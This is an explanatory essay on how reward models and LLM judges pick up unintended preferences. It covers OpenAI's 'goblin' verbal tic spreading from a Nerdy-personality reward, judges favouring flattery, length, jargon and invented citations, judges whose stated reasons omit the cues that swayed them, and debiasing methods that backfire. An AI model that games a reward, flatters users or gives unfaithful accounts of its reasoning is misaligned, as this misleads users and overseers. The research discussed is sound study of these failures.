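Companies publish little about how they train their models, so outside researchers have to guess why a model favours certain words. But OpenAI could search its own training records when its models began to mention goblins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), OpenAI explained the goblins after people noticed a strange instruction in Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres,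 pigeons".

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, dates the first clear sign to November 2025. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and to undercut pretension through playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

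The prompt explains some of the whimsy but doesn't mention goblins. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from policy optimisation that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, one reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score outputs containing either word higher.

That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The outputs also differed by more than one word, whereas Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made matched pairs that differed only in formatting. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI concludes that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards for creature metaphors. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would test this directly,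 but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

OpenAI traces the goblins to a reward signal, but it doesn't say that annotators caused them or explain whether the signal came from human preferences, a language-model judge or something else. The goblins are therefore not a documented annotation artefact. They are relevant here because OpenAI could trace an unintended preference from a reward to a model's everyday answers, including answers that this reward never scored.

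### From one personality to the rest

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. If mentions tripled with the prompt, for example, they roughly tripled without it too, from a much lower starting point. The same network produces both kinds of answer, and the reward did not penalise goblins elsewhere.

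OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread, through the reuse of model outputs as training data:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers.
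5. The model then produces the word even more readily.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate. Once a word is in this data, a new model can learn it from the examples without receiving the original reward. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the spread came from the reused data and how much from the shared network.

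OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to the instruction that people later noticed.

### Training goblins on purpose

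Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread in small open models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary questions whose answers all mentioned goblins. Every training example for a given model began with the same system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's role. They then tested each model with that prompt and with others.

How far the goblin habit spread depended on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and in 39.4% with other prompts. Training with the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt had a much narrower effect, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others. Zhao and colleagues propose that models have a default persona that influences their answers under every prompt, so a habit spreads further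 when the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, the further a prompt's internal representation was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour tended to spread, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

OpenAI's goblins were also heavily concentrated in the Nerdy personality, so the narrow result for the Nerdy sentence does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's account. Earlier training can also make the habit spread more widely. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to mention goblins under three other prompts, mentions averaged 63.8% with the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. When they first trained the same habit with no system prompt, the figure elsewhere was 68.0%, though that first stage alone had already brought it to 46.4%. Reusing goblin answers as general training data could have had a similar effect at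 OpenAI, though these experiments used much smaller models and trained them on example answers rather than with rewards.

OpenAI could look for its problem by searching for specific words. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a LessWrong post, argues that people noticed this case only because the habit involved a single noun, and that shifts in formatting or confidence probably spread unnoticed more often. The post gives no measurements, but a filter for creature words would miss such shifts. Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing what the habit is. During training, they added a penalty for any change in how the model answers without a system prompt. For Qwen with the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

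## Models that apply the cues more strictly than their annotators

A reward model's preference for a cue doesn't show that it differs from people, who may share the preference. In Hu and colleagues' study, for example, all ten reward models preferred detailed answers to concise ones, and so did the human judges. To find out whether a model uses a cue as a criterion where people don't, both have to judge the same pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair should differ as little as possible apart from the cue.

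In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for five cues: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

### Rewriting each answer twice

A program can delete bold text, but it can't make an answer vaguer. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o produce the pairs:

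1. GPT-4o answered a question.
2. It rewrote the answer to add more of one cue. For length and structure, its instructions also said to change nothing else.
3. It rewrote the result to reduce that cue again.
4. The researchers compared the versions from steps 2 and 3 and set the original answer aside.

The second rewrite matters because rewriting leaves traces of its own, such as smoother wording. If only one answer in a pair had been rewritten, a model might respond to those traces.

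Each cue had 100 pairs. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, most of them written by people. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for every cue except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because many of those pairs required specialist knowledge.

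The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a model chooses the version with more of the cue, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can match people's skew and still disagree with them often if it chooses the flattering version as frequently as they do but for different questions.

The rewriting didn't always isolate the cue. In the published example for vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose. A reward model that chose the vague answer may have been responding to its layout.

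### Where models and people differ

The test covered four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. The table gives their average skew alongside people's.

| Cue | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% |

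The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, but the rate varied greatly by cue. It was only 12.6% for structure, which was the models' strongest preference and one that people shared.

On jargon, the models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If their choices had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 49% (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209), so the models matched people's choices no better than chance. The models didn't favour jargon, since they chose it in 47.5% of pairs, but they didn't share the strong dislike of people, who chose it in only 20.9%.

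Some of the disagreement reflects how little the human judges agreed with one another. The study counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so its agreement rate can't fall below 66.7%. For length, the rate was 71.9%, which means the three judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous on one pair in four, although these judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. A second panel would probably have contradicted the first on many length pairs. The overall shares are more reliable than the individual verdicts, and a gap of 26 points between models and people on about 90 pairs is too large to be due to chance.

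Bharadwaj and colleagues also used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%. This is the study's clearest example of models favouring a feature on which people were evenly divided. However, the crowdworkers were reading flattery addressed to somebody else. Visitors to a site like Arena judge replies to their own questions, so they may be more receptive to praise for their own opinions.

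The researchers also calculated the correlation between the amount of each cue and choices between the rewritten answers. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the opposite signs matter more, because they show that on average the model leaned towards the cues while people leaned slightly away from them.

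### Did the training data cause it?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned these preferences from imbalances in the Skywork data and exaggerated them. In the 2,500 training pairs they examined, when only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The rise from 65.5% in training to 89.5% in the test is weak evidence of exaggeration, because even a slight preference can decide almost every pair when little else differs, as with the matched pairs for bold text. People also chose the structured version in about 90% of the rewritten pairs, so a rate that high can occur without training on Skywork.

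Most of the training labels also did not come from people, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call them human. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the collection was assembled and lists people as the annotators for 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs, or 17%. GPT-4 labelled another 10%. The remaining 73% have labels from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, which scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became "preferred" and the lowest-scoring one "rejected". These figures are for the first version of the collection. The four reward models used a second version, which dropped about 5,000 pairs, mostly from an ArmoRM-labelled part, so the human share was slightly higher.

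The study compares reward models with a new group of people rather than with their original annotators, so it doesn't show that the models are stricter than those annotators. A reward model whose preferences differ from the new group's may be reproducing its training labels accurately. This could explain the result for jargon, which the original annotators slightly favoured and the new group disliked.

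The training labels are a poorer explanation for the models' stronger preference for long and vague answers. Each cue had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in the test. If the sample of 2,500 is representative, little in the labels would have trained the models to favour long or vague answers more than people do.

The preferences could instead come from the language models that developers turn into reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models on the same Skywork pairs with identical settings, one starting from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B. They then had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about achievement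 and freedom higher than the Gemma-based model did, and words about love and friendship lower. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through.

Christian and colleagues found that a reward model can keep preferences that its preference data didn't create, but they tested words about values, so their results don't show that a preference for length has the same origin. The preference for length could also come from other training data. Two of the four models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* belong to a family called GRM, and Christian and colleagues say that Llama- and Gemma-based GRMs were trained on a mixture of 632,000 other pairs as well as Skywork.

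### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to reduce the preferences by training the reward models further on new pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer contained a given cue and used GPT-4o to add the cue to the rejected answer. Each new pair ranked the original preferred answer above the altered one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue and added some ordinary examples for the structure and jargon cues.

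The models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
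| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |

After retraining, the reward models chose responses with each cue less often, but their disagreement with people fell by clearly more than chance only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models had favoured no more than people did before retraining.

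One would expect this result from the new pairs, because the cue always appeared in the worse answer. The models could learn to penalise the cue, although they were meant to judge the rest of the answer. That helps if people dislike the cue but hurts if they like it. The experiment also can't show where the preferences came from, because new training pairs can weaken a preference whatever its origin.

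### Cues added to the worse answer

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the two answers are meant to be equally good apart from the cue. In a conflict test, the cue is attached to the worse answer. JudgeBiasBench, a conflict test from Zhou, Huang and colleagues' *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers 12 cues, including length, formatting, a confident tone and invented citations. Other cues in the test, such as the order of the answers or a claim that most people prefer one of them, have less to do with annotators' habits.

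The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For style cues, a language model rewrote both answers, weakening the cue in the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept those where its verdict still matched the original human preference. They tested 18 judges, including seven reward models, and measured how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong with the cue added.

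The table gives results for six of them, in per cent. The accuracy after adding cues is calculated from the published numbers of verdicts that changed in each direction. Prometheus is a small model trained specifically for judging, and the two Skywork models are reward models. The reward models' totals cover only nine cues, because the other three don't apply to models that score one answer at a time.

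| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts lost, all cues | Lost to length | Lost to formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 81.8 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 79.3 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 47.6 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, v0.2 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 46.8 |
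| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 83.0 | 81.5 | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 |

The share of lost verdicts makes the best judges look worse than they are. Claude changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones but also changed 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only two points. Many of these changes must come from the rewriting or from close calls. The fall in accuracy may also understate the cues' effect, since the check by the stronger model probably removed some of the harder pairs. The evidence is clearer for GPT-3.5 and Prometheus, whose accuracy dropped below 50%, meaning they chose the worse answer more often than the better one.

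The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured structure about as much as people did when the answers differed in little else. But on JudgeBiasBench, one of the four, Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2, reversed nearly half of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was rewritten with better formatting. People might do the same. JudgeBiasBench has human preferences only for the original answers, so it can show that a cue overrides quality for a model, but not that it does so more than for people.

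The two Skywork models are useful to compare because both are Llama 3.1 models of the same size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the newer series was trained on 26 million curated pairs, compared with fewer than 80,000 for v0.2. The newer model lost less than half as many correct verdicts to formatting. The training data evidently matters, although the models may also differ in other ways.

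In a cleaner test, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as a reward model with and without extra pairs in which the worse answer had a cue, keeping the training otherwise the same. When the test contained the cues, the model trained without the extra pairs lost 33.3% of its correct verdicts, and the one trained with them lost 14.4%.

These extra pairs, like Bharadwaj and colleagues', seem to have taught the model to penalise the cues. When the model was trained on the ordinary data, adding cues to the worse answers lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 56.9%. With the extra pairs, accuracy instead rose from 75.9% to 77.7%, and with Zhou and colleagues' full method, which also changed the training objective, it rose from 75.5% to 80.5%. A model that ignored the cues should score about the same either way, so the rise suggests that the model had learned to count them against an answer, though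 part of it may come from the filtering of the rewritten pairs.

Newer judges resist some cues well. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong answers headings and typeset equations and left the correct ones in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer 97.6% of the time. But when the wrong answer had invented citations, it picked the correct one only 78.8% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, only 51.0%. Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the same items without the citations, so some of these errors may be due to hard questions. Warning the judges about the cue beforehand raised the scores to 90.6% and 74.8%. The judges could therefore apply the intended standard more consistently than they did by default, so relying on citations looks more like a shortcut than a fixed criterion. All of these questions had factual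 answers, so the high score on formatting may not carry over to essays or advice.

### The reasons that judges give

If a language-model judge treats a cue as a criterion, its explanations of its verdicts might also mention that cue. A reward model outputs only a number, so it gives no explanation.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that judge answers mention the cues that affect their choices. They gave six models pairs of answers, each followed by an irrelevant label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. The models had to give a short reason for each choice. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but never mentioned the date in its reasons.

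Two other judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the same questions. When they compared pieces of creative writing, those figures fell to 0% and 5%, although the dates still affected their choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with similar labels, also found that the judges' reasons often left out what had influenced their verdicts.

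These labels are easier to study than annotation artefacts because a judge that mentions the date has clearly acknowledged the cue, whereas one that praises a long answer as "thorough" or a list as "well organised" may be naming the cue or describing a real merit. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that Wu and Aji's judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified this by praising the answers' surface form. If so, judges do sometimes offer a cue as a reason.

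Asking a model judge whether a cue influenced its verdict corrects only some of its errors. Yin and colleagues had Claude review whether citations had influenced its verdicts. Claude often identified a citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review corrected 28 of 106 wrong verdicts, while a warning given beforehand corrected 62.

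All these explanations concern particular verdicts. A more direct test would be to ask a judge what makes an answer good before showing it any answers, then check whether its stated criteria match its choices between pairs of answers that differ in one cue. Nobody seems to have published such a test for annotation artefacts. *Looking Inward* (2024) offers some reason to think it could be informative. In that study, models trained to predict properties of their own behaviour predicted them more accurately than other models trained on the same data. But an ordinary judge has not had that training.

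## What happens when an artefact is removed

A model that relies less on a cue isn't necessarily closer to the intended standard. It may start to use the cue in reverse, as the newer reward models did when they marked down long mathematics solutions. It may also pick up a different cue, as BERT did when extra training pairs led it to treat passive premises as a sign of non-entailment. Researchers have tried to remove artefacts at several stages between the writing task and the finished model, and at most stages they have run into one or both of these problems.

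### Making annotators use unlikely words

The earliest place to intervene is the writing task itself. In *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, Han, Kim and Oh first had 15 workers write hypotheses for 15 SNLI premises in the ordinary way, one for each label. They then used PMI to find words that these workers had seldom used under a given label. Another 15 workers got the same premises but had to include a word untypical of the label in each hypothesis. A third group could choose from five such words. The paper's abstract describes a ban on give-away words, but its body describes words that workers had to use. The required word presumably varied between items, because a single word required in every contradiction would itself give away the label.

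| Task | Hypothesis-only accuracy above chance | Time for 45 hypotheses | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.9 points | 23 min 35 s | $12.57 |
| One required word | 9.7 points | 53 min 15 s | $6.76 |
| Choice of five words | 11.1 points | 38 min 30 s | $9.35 |

Requiring workers to use a given word in each hypothesis roughly halved the classifier's advantage over guessing, but it added about 40 seconds per hypothesis. Workers received $6 instead of $5, but because of the extra time their hourly pay still fell by almost half. Four of the 15 workers commented that writing a sentence with the word sometimes felt impossible. Entailed hypotheses were especially hard, probably because they can only state what the premise supports, and the word may be unrelated to it.

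Han and colleagues report a highly significant reduction. But their test compares 100 runs of the classifier on each set of hypotheses, so it can't show whether another 15 workers would have produced the same drop. Some cues survived the restriction. A classifier trained on the ordinary hypotheses still beat chance by 7.6 points on the restricted ones, perhaps because workers kept structuring their sentences in the same ways.

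For comparison, the researchers measured an existing dataset in which workers had revised texts to make a different label correct. The classifier's advantage was only 7.0 points, but each item had taken about four minutes. Annotators can evidently produce fewer artefacts if researchers pay for much more of their time. These figures cover only what a hypothesis-only classifier could use. They don't show whether a model trained on the new data would do better on a conflict test.

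### Deleting or reweighting examples

Deleting examples that carry a cue, the obvious way to fix an existing dataset, can create the opposite cue. Suppose a dataset has 300 pairs for each of the three labels, and "no" occurs in 80 contradictions, 10 neutral hypotheses and 10 entailed ones, so that 80% of the hypotheses with "no" are contradictions. If a researcher deletes those 80 contradictions, "no" remains in 20 pairs, none of which is a contradiction. A model trained on the remaining data could learn never to label a hypothesis containing "no" as a contradiction, even when it is one.

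Deleting 72 of the 80 contradictions that contain "no" works better. The word then occurs in 3.5% of the remaining contradictions and 3.3% of the other pairs, so it is nearly useless for predicting the label. Reweighting has the same effect without deleting anything. The researcher multiplies the loss on each of the 80 contradictions by 0.1, so together they count as much as eight ordinary pairs.

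Both calculations deal with one cue, whereas SNLI has many modest ones. Deleting the 72 contradictions also changes the balance of other cues, such as their length and the rest of their wording. Even if "no" and "outdoors" are each balanced across labels, their combination may still predict a label.

Researchers can instead use classifiers to find the cues. Adversarial filtering methods such as AFLite train many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, delete the items these classifiers most easily get right, and repeat this on what remains. A gentler version keeps the easy items but gives them less weight in training. Neither version requires a list of cues, but an item may also be easy to classify because it is a plain example of the intended standard.

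Gururangan and colleagues' Hard set, which contains the SNLI test items that fastText got wrong, shows why one round of filtering isn't enough. Anyone who knows fastText's answer to a Hard item can rule out that label and guess between the other two, which will be right about half the time instead of a third. A model trained on data filtered this way could still use the old cues in reverse. A second round of filtering with new classifiers may detect these reversed cues.

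Deleting biased examples can also make a reward model less accurate. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used the method of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues to add pairs that favoured bold text and lists. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture chose the bold version of an answer 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. Deleting the format-biased examples lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points on the four parts of RewardBench. The added pairs made up only about 2% of the data, so their loss alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The filter may also have removed many ordinary pairs that contained formatting.

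### Training a reward model to ignore a cue

Li and colleagues propose a method that keeps all the data and penalises the reward model for retaining information about the cue:

1. They label every training pair for the cue, for example by whether the preferred answer is the longer one.
2. A small second network tries to predict this label from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers.
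3. The reward model learns from the preferences as usual, but its loss also rises when the second network can predict the label.
4. The second network keeps training alongside the reward model, so it can find the cue if the reward model starts to represent it in a new way.

The total loss is

preference loss + λ × estimated information about the cue,

where λ sets how much the second part matters. The estimate measures how much better the second network predicts a pair's own cue label than the labels of other pairs in the same batch. It is close to zero if the representations are no help. Unlike a penalty on the correlation between reward and length, it can also detect relationships that don't follow a straight line.

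With the planted formatting, this method brought the preference for bold text to 51.2% and the preference for lists to 52.0%. It was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on three parts of RewardBench, but 5.3 points less accurate on the fourth.

The method also worked well against flattery planted in the training data. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the training pairs, and in 70% of those cases they added it to the preferred answer. In their conflict test, they added the phrase to the worse answer. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on unaltered pairs to 79.7% on the conflict test, while the debiased model's fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%.

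Length was harder to remove. The correlation between reward and length on a public benchmark fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The labels probably did not simply teach the model to favour long answers, because the preferred answers in its training data, the Skywork pairs, were shorter on average than the rejected ones. As in the previous section, the preference may have come from the language model on which the researchers built the reward model. Some of the correlation may also be legitimate, since it was calculated across answers to different prompts.

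### Removing one direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues wanted a correction that doesn't require retraining. They started with correct solutions to mathematics problems, some concise and some verbose, that they had used to test reward models for length bias.

Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over the verbose solutions and over the concise ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that points from concise to verbose. To score a new answer, they replace h with

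h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies in the verbose direction. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, the correction changes it by −(p · h)(w · p). For example, if a verbose answer has p · h = 4, a concise one has p · h = 1, and w · p = 0.5, the original model gives the verbose answer 1.5 points extra. The correction takes away that difference and leaves the rest of the score alone.

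| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward–length correlation, DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Reward–length correlation, Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Average size of correlation within a prompt, general questions | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Average size of correlation within a prompt, mathematics | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the highest-scoring of 64 mathematics solutions | 62.1% | 62.8% |
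| Average accuracy on RewardBench2 | 70.1% | 69.3% |

The correlation rose for Skywork-Llama-8B because that model had been giving verbose solutions lower scores, and the correction removed this penalty. The probe built from mathematics problems therefore worked in the expected direction on RewardBench2, a general benchmark. But the researchers built a new probe from similar questions for the within-prompt test on general questions, so that result doesn't show that one probe works everywhere.

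The reward models were also biased against hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. The same technique reduced this bias, so the models chose a hedged correct answer over a confident wrong one more often.

Removing a direction didn't work for agreement with the user. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, when the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Removing a direction removes everything that lies along it, so the method can work only if the model represents the cue separately from useful information.

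How much to remove also depends on the model. In another experiment, the researchers labelled answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Removing half left the second model's correlation unchanged.

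### Better on hard items, worse on easy ones

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three other corrections that need no retraining. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every character. Another, length regression, estimates how the reward varies with length over many answers and subtracts the estimate. The third, the paper's own method, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with five cues, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixes each neuron at its median value.

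They tested the corrections on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more attractive style on its Easy items, but the worse answer does on its Hard items, so judging by style gives the wrong answer there. The table gives accuracy in per cent for FsfairX, the reward model whose training data Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had examined.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
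| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Length regression raised accuracy on the Hard items by 30 points but lowered it on the Easy items by 29. A paper that reported only a conflict test would miss this loss. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on both sets, whereas this one now does much better when the more stylish answer is the worse one, so the correction has reversed its preference. On GRM, a smaller reward model, the same method gave 69.5% on Easy items and 67.0% on Hard ones, which is close to neutral, so a correction that suits one reward model can overshoot badly on another.

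Shinoda and colleagues stress that their method avoids this trade-off, though for FsfairX it did so mainly by changing very little. The method had some benefit in later training. When GRM was used to choose the training pairs for Llama 3 8B, the correction raised the resulting model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9%. The model's answers were no shorter, so the improvement can't have come from reducing excess length.

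### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction can also work on the cue it targets but make something else worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They imagine training a language model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and comparing the answers. If the correction changes the average amount of some other unwanted feature and the answers don't improve, they call it substitution. If the answers improve despite such a change, they call it a contaminated success. If the answers get worse without such a change, they call it overcorrection.

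To see whether substitution happens in practice, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with one of the newer Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward − λ × tokens / 100.

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the runs that had no penalty with those that had the largest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 204 | 170 |
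| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training with the penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also grew more confident while getting far more of TriviaQA's factual questions wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without the penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

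Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the loss of hedging phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". These phrases use up tokens, and reward models already tend to score them low, so a length penalty makes the language model even more likely to drop them. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence is small and the fall in accuracy is large. Much of that fall could have a simpler cause, such as the model having less room to work towards an answer. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't penalise hedging would help to separate the two explanations.

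Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, though there was also reason to expect a penalty on length to increase it. In 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault, those that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter on average.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on such a set can be identical for a success, a substitution and an overcorrection. The proof extends a calculation from the section on length. There, a reward of a per token shifted the average length by a × σ² / β. If confidence varies together with length in the starting model's answers, the same reward also shifts confidence, by

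a × covariance of length and confidence / β.

Removing the reward for length also removes this second shift. The effect on confidence therefore depends on how length and confidence are correlated in the starting model's answers, which can't be measured from a test set of other people's answers.

The proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1. Only quality matters, but the faulty reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. The researchers then consider four starting models that differ only in how the features correlate in their answers. With β = 1, the correction has these effects on the trained models:

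| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so any score computed on the test set is also the same in all four. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer, and adding more test items of the same kind wouldn't change this.

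Confidence falls in the substitution row. The formal definition of substitution includes a change in another unwanted feature in either direction, so it is broader than the name suggests. For confidence to rise, as it did in the experiment, length and confidence must be negatively correlated, as we would expect if hedging makes answers longer.

The proof shows that a fixed test set can fail in this way, but not how often. Such tests have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models and compared their accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the answers each one led to. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after policy optimisation.

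The argument also assumes that the test answers differ from those of the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and β is known, developers can estimate the outcome in advance by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(reward / β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. The framework also requires somebody to decide which features are unwanted. Because it compares averages, it can miss changes that don't affect the average.

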